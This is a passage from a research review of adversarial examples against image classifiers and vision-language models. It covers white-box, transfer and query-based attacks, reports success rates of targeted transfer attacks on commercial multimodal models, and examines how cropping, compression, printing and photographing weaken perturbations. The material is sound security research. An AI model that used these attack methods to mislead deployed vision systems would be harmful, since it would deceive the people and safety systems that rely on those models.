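Security provides a stronger reason to study white-box attacks. An attacker who has the model's weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. For the same goal and perturbation budget, the best white-box attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best black-box attack, and a defence that withstands the former also withstands the latter. Security engineers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

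The guarantee applies only to the best informed attack, and a tester can't be sure of having found it. Defensive distillation withstood several white-box attacks until Carlini and Wagner changed the loss function. Even a perfect test would only set an upper limit on the damage, without showing how often anyone attacks this way.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples made by real attackers. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that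 might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, or restyled or omitted the company name, and none of this suggested that they had computed gradients.

The search could have missed the most successful attacks, because it covered only pages that left the detector uncertain, and a well-made adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong. When Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients, their answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would have a motive to repeat them.

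These findings weaken the case for using white-box results to predict crime, but not for using them to test defences. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the worst-case test as appropriate for research, but they argue that a company also has to weigh the attacker's costs and likely gains, and that defences against less informed attackers deserve study too.

### Models that attackers can download

For some targets, the white-box assumption is realistic. Researchers have attacked OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system whose source code is public. In a 2021 survey of mobile apps, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps using machine learning did not protect their models at all. An attacker can copy such a model from the phone.

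Partial access may also be enough for an attack. Many vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text, contain CLIP or a similar network with public weights. An attacker may be able to study that component even when the rest of the model is secret.

Models with public weights differ in how easily they can be fooled. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attempts to make open-weight models mistake one image for another, randomly chosen one. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only around 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. These figures describe one attack, and a method designed for Phi-3.5-Vision might do better.

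An attacker who has the model may still not know the whole system. A deployed product may resize or filter an image before it reaches the model, and may apply further rules to the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that papers often call an attacker "white-box" for knowing the model, without specifying what the attacker knows about these other components.

### What published papers assume

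In the best-documented count, from the same survey, Apruzzese and colleagues screened 1,549 papers from four leading computer-security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. About half of the 88 concerned evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, while the others covered matters such as corrupting training data or stealing models. Of the 88, 63% used images as test data, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

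The survey found that most defence papers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and that attack papers increasingly limit what the attacker knows. It gives no percentage for white-box papers, and counting the rows in its table of threat models would understate how common white-box experiments are. The table records only the weakest attacker in each paper, so a paper that tests both white-box and black-box attacks appears as black-box. Apruzzese and colleagues also declined to derive a trend from the table because the scenarios differed too much.

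The papers also defined "white-box" differently. Some gave a white-box attacker the training data and others did not, and one paper's "grey-box" attacker knew about as much as another's "white-box" attacker. Any figure for the percentage of research that is white-box would therefore depend on the definition used.

In a survey of research on images, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) describe most of the literature of 2017 and 2018 as white-box and see a shift since then towards attackers with less access. Another survey, by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), found 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in work from 2014 to 2023. They searched specifically for black-box papers, so their count doesn't show what share of the whole field is black-box, but 164 is far too many to dismiss as a few exceptions.

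### Transfer from a substitute model

The oldest attack that doesn't require the target's weights uses a substitute model. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute for the same task, uses its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and submits that example to the target. An attacker who has no labelled training data can send images to the target and train the substitute on the target's outputs.

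Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this method on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, their adversarial examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Both classifiers sorted handwritten digits into ten classes and were much easier targets than a network trained on varied photographs.

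On ImageNet, the attacker's goal makes a large difference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples often transferred between networks, but that the label chosen for a targeted attack almost never did. They improved targeted transfer by attacking several substitutes at once. In its simplest form, the attacker of $M$ substitutes solves

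$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,J_m(x+\delta,\,t),$$

where $J_m$ is the loss of substitute $m$ for the target class $t$, and $w_m$ is its weight in the sum. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one network does little to reduce the other losses, so the search favours directions that the networks share. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' finding that some perturbations exploit features of the data while others work on only one set of weights.

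Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, altered a photograph of a Labrador so that ResNet-50 labelled it a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence. VGG16, which has a different architecture, labelled the same altered image a golden retriever. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples transfer weakly. They then used the altered image as the starting point for a second attack, on VGG16. The resulting image made both networks answer "tennis ball", but it was more visibly distorted. They demonstrated this on individual images and gave no success rate. The first attack clearly failed to make VGG16 answer "tennis ball", but it may still count as a successful untargeted attack, since "golden retriever" is also the wrong label for a Labrador.

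Later methods make the perturbation depend less on the substitute. According to Suya and colleagues, some smooth the gradient over successive steps, some alter the input at each step, and others disrupt the network's intermediate features instead of its final scores. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from tests in which the substitute and the target were trained on the same or very similar data. Suya and colleagues note that removing this overlap can reduce success considerably.

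*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested mismatches between the substitute and the target model, using 14 attacks in about 13,000 tests. Attacks succeeded less often when the two models had learned from different data sources or from data with a different balance of classes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer can be almost as potent as a white-box attack, but they assume that the attacker makes up for the missing weights with information about the training data or the training process. Their conclusion is compatible with the earlier result, but it does not apply to an outsider who knows nothing about how a company trained its model. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) that physical attacks can also transfer poorly, in their case camouflage tested on unfamiliar object detectors.

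### Searching with queries

An attacker who can query the target repeatedly may not need a substitute. The first such attacks on deep networks estimated the gradient from the model's scores. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied the central difference to a few randomly chosen pixel values at a time and updated those values without first estimating the whole gradient. Its untargeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 88.9% of images, using up to 192,000 slope estimates per image.

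Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixel values together. They drew $n$ random patterns $u_i$, each the size of the image, and compared the target class's probability $p$ after adding and subtracting a small multiple $\sigma$ of each pattern:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(x+\sigma u_i)-p(x-\sigma u_i)\big]u_i.$$

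Patterns contribute positively to the estimate if they raise the probability and negatively if they lower it. With $n=50$, one estimate takes 100 queries. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors partly cancel over many steps. The targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet images with a budget of about 13 grey levels, and the median successful attack took 11,550 queries. Computing one complete gradient by central differences would take 26 times as many queries.

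*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) introduced the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, which uses random search. The attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square within the budget and keeps the change if it brings the scores closer to a misclassification. The squares start large and shrink. With the same budget of about 13 grey levels, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 took an average of 73 queries and almost always succeeded. The gradient estimate above took about 150 times as many queries, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because that attack had to produce a chosen label.

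The hardest setting for these methods is a service that returns only a label. Most small changes to an image don't change the label, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting from an image that the model already misclassified, such as random noise. They moved it towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping only steps that left the label wrong. The image ended up close to the original, just across the decision boundary. The search took about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50.

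Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, and sometimes do better than attacks that receive more information. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, assuming that the service returned only the top label and its score. Their adaptation of Square Attack easily beat the previous best method for this setting, but a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly beat both. Only one earlier attack in their survey was designed for services that return a few top scores, which is common in commercial products. The result therefore probably reflects a lack of research on attacks that use top scores more than a disadvantage of having the score.

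Real services can make query-based attacks harder by charging for each query, limiting the rate of queries or blocking an account that sends thousands of nearly identical images. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as four layers of defence, the first of which tries to stop automated activity before an image classifier is involved. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Some defences compare each query with earlier ones and reject it if it is too similar, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that black-box attackers can still defeat them.

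The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of effort. In a 2021 competition to alter phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, the winning team of two used 320 queries but submitted its last entry after 42 days. A contestant working alone used 608 queries but had finished by day 12. The contestants edited web pages, but query counts could be an equally poor guide to working time in attacks on images.

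### Commercial vision-language models

Transfer attacks avoid most of these restrictions because the attacker can prepare the image offline and submit it once. The main uncertainty is whether a public substitute resembles the secret model closely enough. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models for this reason. It tests those models with a stronger attack that combines several substitutes with random changes to the input.

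The most extensive recent results come from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target photograph, then tried to alter the first so that a commercial model would describe it as though it were the second. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues had also adopted this limit, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

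Jia and colleagues computed the perturbation on five public networks, including three versions of CLIP. The attack, IAU-FOA, takes 300 steps of one grey level to make the networks' internal representation of the altered photograph resemble that of the target. It compares the whole images, and also sorts their patches into ten groups and matches similar groups. At each step it averages the gradient over five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance.

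Each commercial model was then asked to describe the altered photograph and the target photograph separately, in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, and an attack counted as successful if the rating was at least 0.5 out of 1. The table shows success rates over the 1,000 pairs for this attack and two earlier ones that used the same substitutes and budget. Jia and colleagues tested the last five models in August 2026.

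| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
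| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These are targeted attacks, the kind that hardly transferred at all between ImageNet networks in 2016. Under the same rules, an older attack called COA scored only 0.1% on average over the first six models, so GPT-4o, the automatic judge, seldom gave a passing rating when an attack had failed. A passing rating means only that the descriptions share a main subject, not that the model gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted.

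The average success rate was 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the last five. The lower figure probably better predicts how the attack would do on an unfamiliar model, because Jia and colleagues chose some of its settings by testing them on the first six. They used samples of 100 pairs for these tests, and the finished attack averaged 85.5% on them, about ten points more than on the full set. Results from such small samples are uncertain, including the finding that success fell to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour.

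Other recent work also finds that commercial models are vulnerable, though to very different degrees. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using three CLIP networks as substitutes. On Claude 3.5, its attack changed the description in 67% of cases but produced the intended content in only 26%. The corresponding rates for M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-v2, were 52% and 7%. Jia and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 53.5% for M-Attack on the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The two papers used different substitutes and may have scored success differently, so the higher rate does not show that Claude became easier to fool.

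*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) provides contrary evidence for one family of models. Its attack alters a picture and its caption, and the model must then judge whether they match. The smaller GPT-5 models resisted this attack better than the smaller GPT-4.1 models. Earlier, in *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), pictures of cats altered so that the public model Florence-2 identified them as dogs also misled GPT-4V. That preliminary test was illustrated with a few successful examples, so it shows that transfer was possible but not how often it worked.

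### How far "mostly white-box" still holds

Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the literature from 2017 and 2018 was white-box. Whether this is true of later work depends on what "white-box" means. If it means that the attacker has the target's weights, a large and growing body of research is not white-box, although defence papers still commonly assume this access. If it refers to how attackers compute the perturbation, the description is still largely accurate, even for attacks on commercial models. A transfer attack runs a white-box method on a substitute model. IAU-FOA, for example, used the gradients of five networks whose weights were public. Only query attacks can work without any model's internals, and some of them still use a substitute to find a good starting point.

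The need for gradients is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the threat, because an attacker can obtain them from another model. In 2026 tests, images altered this way made several widely used commercial systems give the attacker's chosen false description more than half the time. In those tests, however, the attacker uploaded the altered images as files, so they did not pass through a camera.

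## What happens to ordinary adversarial examples when the image is distorted or photographed?

Between 2015 and 2018, several groups took adversarial examples made by standard methods and cropped, compressed, scanned or photographed them. Few of the attacks were designed to withstand such distortion. The share of examples that still worked ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the attack method, the size of the perturbation and the kind of distortion.

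### Measuring the damage

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the destruction rate, for their study of printed photographs. Let $x_k$ be one of $n$ images with true label $y_k$, let $x'_k$ be its adversarial version, and let $T$ be the distortion. The function $C(x,y)$ equals 1 if the network labels $x$ as $y$, and 0 if it does not. The destruction rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k,y_k)\,[1-C(x'_k,y_k)]\,C(T(x'_k),y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k,y_k)\,[1-C(x'_k,y_k)]}.$$

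The destruction rate is the fraction of successfully attacked images that the network labels correctly again after the distortion. An attack succeeds if the network labelled the image correctly before it and wrongly after it. Suppose the network recognizes 80 of 100 photographs, and an attack fools it on 60 of those. If 24 of the 60 regain their correct label after being printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 24/60, or 40%.

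The destruction rate can make an attack look more robust than it is. If an attacker wants the network to label a dog as an aeroplane and it labels the photographed print as a teapot, the attack has missed its target, but the formula doesn't count the adversarial example as destroyed. The formula also doesn't account for whether the network can still recognize the unaltered image after the same distortion. A camera too far away to show the object clearly would produce a low destruction rate, because the network would misclassify everything.

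### Cropping

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested cropping, one of the simplest distortions, in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They attacked three ImageNet networks with L-BFGS and a version of the fast gradient sign method, in both cases looking for the smallest perturbation that worked. They then cropped each image to a hand-drawn box around the object and resized the crop to fit the network. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

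AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on the original images and 0.5% on the L-BFGS examples. Cropping these examples raised it to 78.0%. The sign perturbations were somewhat harder to remove, and cropping raised AlexNet's accuracy only to 72.1%. VGG recovered least with this crop, reaching 68.6%, compared with 85.4% on the original images.

Removing distracting background probably explains little of the improvement from cropping, because cropping unaltered images raised accuracy by only about two to six percentage points. Luo and colleagues also computed new L-BFGS perturbations for images that they had already cropped to the object, then shifted the crop slightly so that background made up 12% of it. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, although there had been almost no background to remove. A slight change of crop therefore usually undoes an attack computed for one particular crop.

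These were the smallest perturbations that worked, so weakening them slightly could make them fail. When Luo and colleagues instead set every sign perturbation to 5.3 grey levels, cropping to the object raised accuracy only from 8.6% to 52.3% for AlexNet and from 12.4% to 48.7% for VGG.

### Simulated scanning

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, considered whether an attacker could alter the handwritten amount on a cheque. They printed a digit, scanned it, noted how the image had changed, and imitated those changes in software. They tested 10,000 unaltered digits and two sets of 10,000 adversarial ones, one made with the fast gradient sign method and the other with the fast gradient value method, which uses the gradient itself instead of only its signs. The table shows how many digits a small network classified correctly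 after each distortion.

| Distortion | Unaltered digits | Gradient sign | Gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Conversion to black and white | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

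The network misread every adversarial digit before the distortion, so the last two columns are effectively destruction rates. Shifting the image by one pixel undid about two thirds of the attacks. Converting every pixel to pure black or white undid nearly all of them, because a faint grey perturbation disappears unless it pushes a pixel across the threshold. Handwriting recognition software commonly does this conversion anyway.

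Graese and colleagues concluded that for reading text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". That goes further than their results justify. They had increased the sign perturbations only until the label changed, so these attacks too were barely strong enough to work even before the images were distorted. The black-and-white conversion also works only because digits are almost black and white already. In an initial test on ImageNet, the four distortions together restored the correct label for 63% of 15,000 fast gradient sign examples.

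They also estimated the risk to a self-driving car, arguing that if each frame has a 90% chance of being read correctly, the chance of 15 errors in 30 frames is about one in a million. On their assumptions, the chance of 15 or more errors is actually about one in 28 million. The estimate's main weakness is that it treats the frames as independent. Successive frames show almost the same view, so a perturbation that fools the network in one is likely to fool it in the next.

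Graese and colleagues acknowledged that scanning offers no protection when the attacker supplies the image file directly, for example to get a picture past a filter.

### Compression

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied it, at a quality setting of 75 out of 100, to fast gradient sign examples made from the ImageNet validation images. OverFeat, the network they tested, was 58% accurate on the original images.

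| Budget in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage at the smallest budget but little at the largest, even though people could barely see the largest perturbations. The researchers also recorded how compression changed each pixel value, shuffled those changes randomly across the image, and added them to the adversarial image. This lowered accuracy from 23% to 7% at a budget of one grey level. The benefit of compression therefore depends on where it changes the image, not just on how much noise it adds.

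### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone and fed the photos back to Inception v3. They did not carefully control the lighting, distance or angle, but they used normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. Codes in the corners of each page let software correct the perspective and crop each picture to its original size. The experiment therefore tested printing, camera noise, blur and slight misalignment, but hardly tested changes of viewpoint.

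For each attack and budget they used 102 randomly chosen images. They then repeated the test with 102 preselected images, which the network had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label. The table shows the destruction rates for budgets of 2 to 16 grey levels.

| Attack | Images | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
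| Fast | Preselected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | Preselected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | Preselected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

The fast method, which needs the least computation, kept its effect best when its images were printed and photographed. With a budget of 16, the network was 36.3% accurate on the image files and 36.4% accurate on photographs of the prints, so photographing the prints made no overall difference. For the least-likely-class attack at the same budget, accuracy rose from 1.0% on the files to 60.0% on the photographs, close to the 71.1% for photographs of clean prints. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference between the attacks to the finer perturbations that iterative methods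 produce.

Preselection made the fast method's examples more likely to survive being photographed and the iterative methods' examples less likely to survive. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that a photograph disrupts. A network's confidence in the wrong label is therefore a poor guide to whether an iterative attack will survive, although allowing larger pixel changes usually helps.

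The percentages come from small samples. For random images, the destruction rate is calculated only from images on which the attack had fooled the classifier, and there were about 50 of these for the fast method at a budget of 16. Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 5.1% and 87.5% is much too large for that.

Photographing an adversarial image could weaken the attack even when the network still chose the wrong label. For preselected images and the fast method at a budget of 8, only 14.6% regained the correct label, but the true class returned to the network's five highest scores in 70.8% of cases.

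Kurakin and colleagues separated the effects of the camera by applying distortions one at a time, in software, to 1,000 images with a budget of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80 or 90% of the iterative examples, but no distortion destroyed every example.

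The researchers' phone-app demonstration, which they also gave live at the 2016 GeekPwn hacking event, used printed examples to fool a different network. They reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack was possible.

### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues objected that a car photographs a sign from more than one position. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, using 100 photographs of stop signs taken from a car. They cropped the photographs to the sign, altered them with three attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. If the sign fills the width of the page, these distances correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a stop sign 76 cm wide. They repeated the experiment with 30 signs altered to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier.

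Lu and colleagues used large perturbations to show that even strong attacks would fail, and mentioned that smaller ones had done worse. Their fast attack had a budget of 51 grey levels, more than three times the largest in Kurakin and colleagues' photographs.

| Computed against | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | 65% | 28% | | |
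| Detector | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% | | |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The main evidence for the claim that distance defeats the attack is that the destruction rate on the detector rose as the camera moved back, from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS. But the detector found about the same share of the signs altered by the iterative attack at 0.5 m (29%) and 1.5 m (27%), while its detection rate for unaltered signs fell from 65% to 28%.

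The published percentages suggest that, at each distance, Lu and colleagues counted only signs whose unaltered print the detector had found from there. At 1.5 m that leaves 28 signs, and 24 of 28 gives the reported 86%. These were presumably the clearest signs, and so the hardest to hide. The results show that the attack had almost no effect at 1.5 m, but not that the detector reads stop signs well from that distance.

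For the fast attack on the classifier, the destruction rate instead fell with distance, from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m. These rates apparently represent only 14 of 20 signs and 2 of 9 signs, respectively. The perturbation was coarser than those made for the detector, and Lu and colleagues thought this made it easier to see from a distance. They concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance, which need not be the shortest. The table's caption says that YOLO, the detector, performed all the evaluations. If so, this half of the table measures how well examples made for the classifier transfer to the detector.

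Lu and colleagues then attached printed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and the detector running at two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognized it in all the others, and the researchers thought this was probably an ordinary error. They suspected that the camera never came close enough to capture the perturbation. This would support their argument about cars, which should recognize a sign well before coming within two metres of it. They proposed that cars take a majority vote over recent frames.

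In a small test of viewing angle, with the camera about 20 cm from a poster, the detector labeled an altered sign a toilet from one direction but still recognized the clean sign beside it. From other angles, it recognized both signs.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that it tried to change every number in the detector's output, including box positions, so it was largely aimed at outputs unrelated to recognizing a stop sign. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) describes a later test with three altered stop signs and another detector, Faster R-CNN. It still detected the two printed signs with smaller perturbations but had difficulty with the one with a large perturbation.

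### Very small changes of view

Ordinary adversarial examples can be fragile. OpenAI altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the more probable label again. The network's input is 299 pixels wide, so this enlargement moves each edge outwards by only about 0.3 of a pixel.

Gurbaxani and Mishra found similar sensitivity in a picture of a Labrador that they had altered to make ResNet-50 label it a tennis ball. Removing one row of pixels from the 224-by-224 picture reduced the network's confidence in "tennis ball" from 75.65% to 50.25%. Cropping it to 223 by 222 changed the label to golden retriever. Rotating the picture by one degree brought back the correct label. Brightness had much less effect. The label stayed "tennis ball" when the picture was 50% brighter, and changed to golden retriever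 only when it was 100% brighter.

Each of these demonstrations used a single picture and gave no destruction rate, so they show that a tiny change can defeat an adversarial example, but not that it usually does. Two of the changes to the Labrador picture defeated only the targeted attack, because the classifier then answered "golden retriever", which is still wrong.

### Later tests

More recent experiments also found that printing and photographing undid the attack on some pictures but not others. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated Kurakin and colleagues' test with six pictures, a colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50. The network recognized five of the six clean pictures, both as files and as photographed prints. After 12 steps of PGD, it recognized none of the files. Once they were printed and photographed,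 it recognized three at each budget of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and two at a budget of 16, though six pictures are too few to give a useful rate. When the researchers included the printer and camera in the attack's calculations, the network recognized none of the photographs at budgets of 4 or more.

*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a larger test, with 100 prints photographed from 10 cm away. It reports that an existing attack produced its chosen label much less often after the images were photographed.

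Scanned ballots are close to the case Graese and colleagues had in mind. For *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), researchers altered 500 images of unmarked bubbles so that a classifier would read them as marked, then printed and scanned them. They computed the changes with Auto-PGD, without accounting for print-and-scan noise or the software that cleans up the scan. With changes limited to 16 grey levels, which they judged invisible on paper, the attack remained very effective against a support vector machine and the transformer network CaiT, while ResNet-20 and Twins had some resistance. Twins and VGG-16 had been highly vulnerable to the image files but were not especially vulnerable to the scans, so digital tests were a poor predictor of a classifier's vulnerability on paper. An election also gives the attacker an unusual advantage, because whoever prints the ballots can use one successful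 image many times.

Printing an adversarial pattern can also weaken its effect on detectors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a digital patch reduced detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but a printed version reduced it only to 0.90. Printing had changed the colour of more than 99% of the patch's pixels at least slightly.

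Adversarial perturbations against vision-language models often keep much of their effect after mild processing of the image file. *PrivMark* (2026) describes a perturbation intended to protect people's privacy by making such models refuse to answer questions about a photograph. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, refused 2.8% of the time on unaltered photographs and 72.7% of the time on protected ones. Resizing the protected photographs to 0.9 of their original size, a much larger change than it takes to defeat OpenAI's cat image, left the refusal rate at 71.2%. JPEG compression reduced it to 44.8% at quality 90 and to 23.7% at quality 50, a setting that visibly degrades the picture.

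Random noise weakened attacks more in another test of LLaVA. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that attacks reduced the model's performance on captioning and question answering almost to zero. Adding noise to the image before the model processed it raised performance to about the level of models specially trained to resist attacks, but this did not hold against attackers who could adapt fully to the defence.

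Compression can't remove a perturbation added afterwards, so the order of compression and attack matters too. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Compressing the images after a fast gradient sign attack raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%, still well below the 79.26% on clean images. When they compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8.46%. They argue that compression strengthens the attack by bringing images closer to the decision boundary. The size of that effect is unclear, because one of their tables lists accuracy under the ordinary attack as 10.03%, which would make the difference less than two points.

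Attacks on commercial models have to survive whatever processing the service applies to an uploaded image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard attacks computed on public CLIP models transfer reliably to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, so any resizing or compression by those services evidently did not stop them. However, many transfer attacks vary the image randomly while computing the perturbation, so their survival is weak evidence that perturbations made for one exact image would also survive.

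### Do the attacks fail reliably?

A perturbation that is barely large enough to change the label usually fails after a small crop, and a finely tuned perturbation aimed at an unlikely class usually fails when the image is printed and photographed. Blur, noise and compression are also effective against iterative attacks, but moderate changes in brightness are not. The evidence that adversarial examples are fragile is therefore much weaker for changes in lighting than for changes in scale and position. None of these experiments tested shadows, glare or coloured light.

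Ordinary adversarial examples do not always stop working when the image is distorted or photographed. At a perturbation budget of 16, photographing the fast method's preselected examples stopped only about one in twenty from fooling the classifier, even though the method was not designed to survive a camera. Crawford and colleagues' PGD examples also kept their target label about 95% of the time under random crops, flips and small rotations, although those were digital tests on tiny images. The attacks most effective on image files often lost the most effectiveness when photographed, so a study that tests only the subtlest perturbations will overestimate how fragile adversarial examples are.

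How much a failure rate matters also depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants a single misread photograph can print a hundred altered images, test them with a phone and a copy of the model, and keep the ones that work, which would be about ten if the destruction rate is 90%. But if a car approaching a stop sign takes a majority vote over the frames it captures, the same perturbation has to work over a range of distances and angles. None of the altered signs did so in Lu and colleagues' drives.

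## Why does a small change of view undo a small perturbation?

When a camera moves, the pattern on the object shifts relative to the network's grid of pixels, loses fine detail and changes colour slightly. Each change weakens the perturbation in a different way, so whether the attack still works depends on how much stronger than necessary the perturbation was originally.

### A shifted pattern no longer matches the weights

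Luo and colleagues explained their cropping results by splitting the network's score into two parts. Close to a photograph $x$ of an object that the network recognizes, they treated the network as a weighted sum with weights $w$. If $T$ is a crop or shift and $\delta$ is the perturbation, then

$$w \cdot T(x+\delta) = w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(\delta).$$

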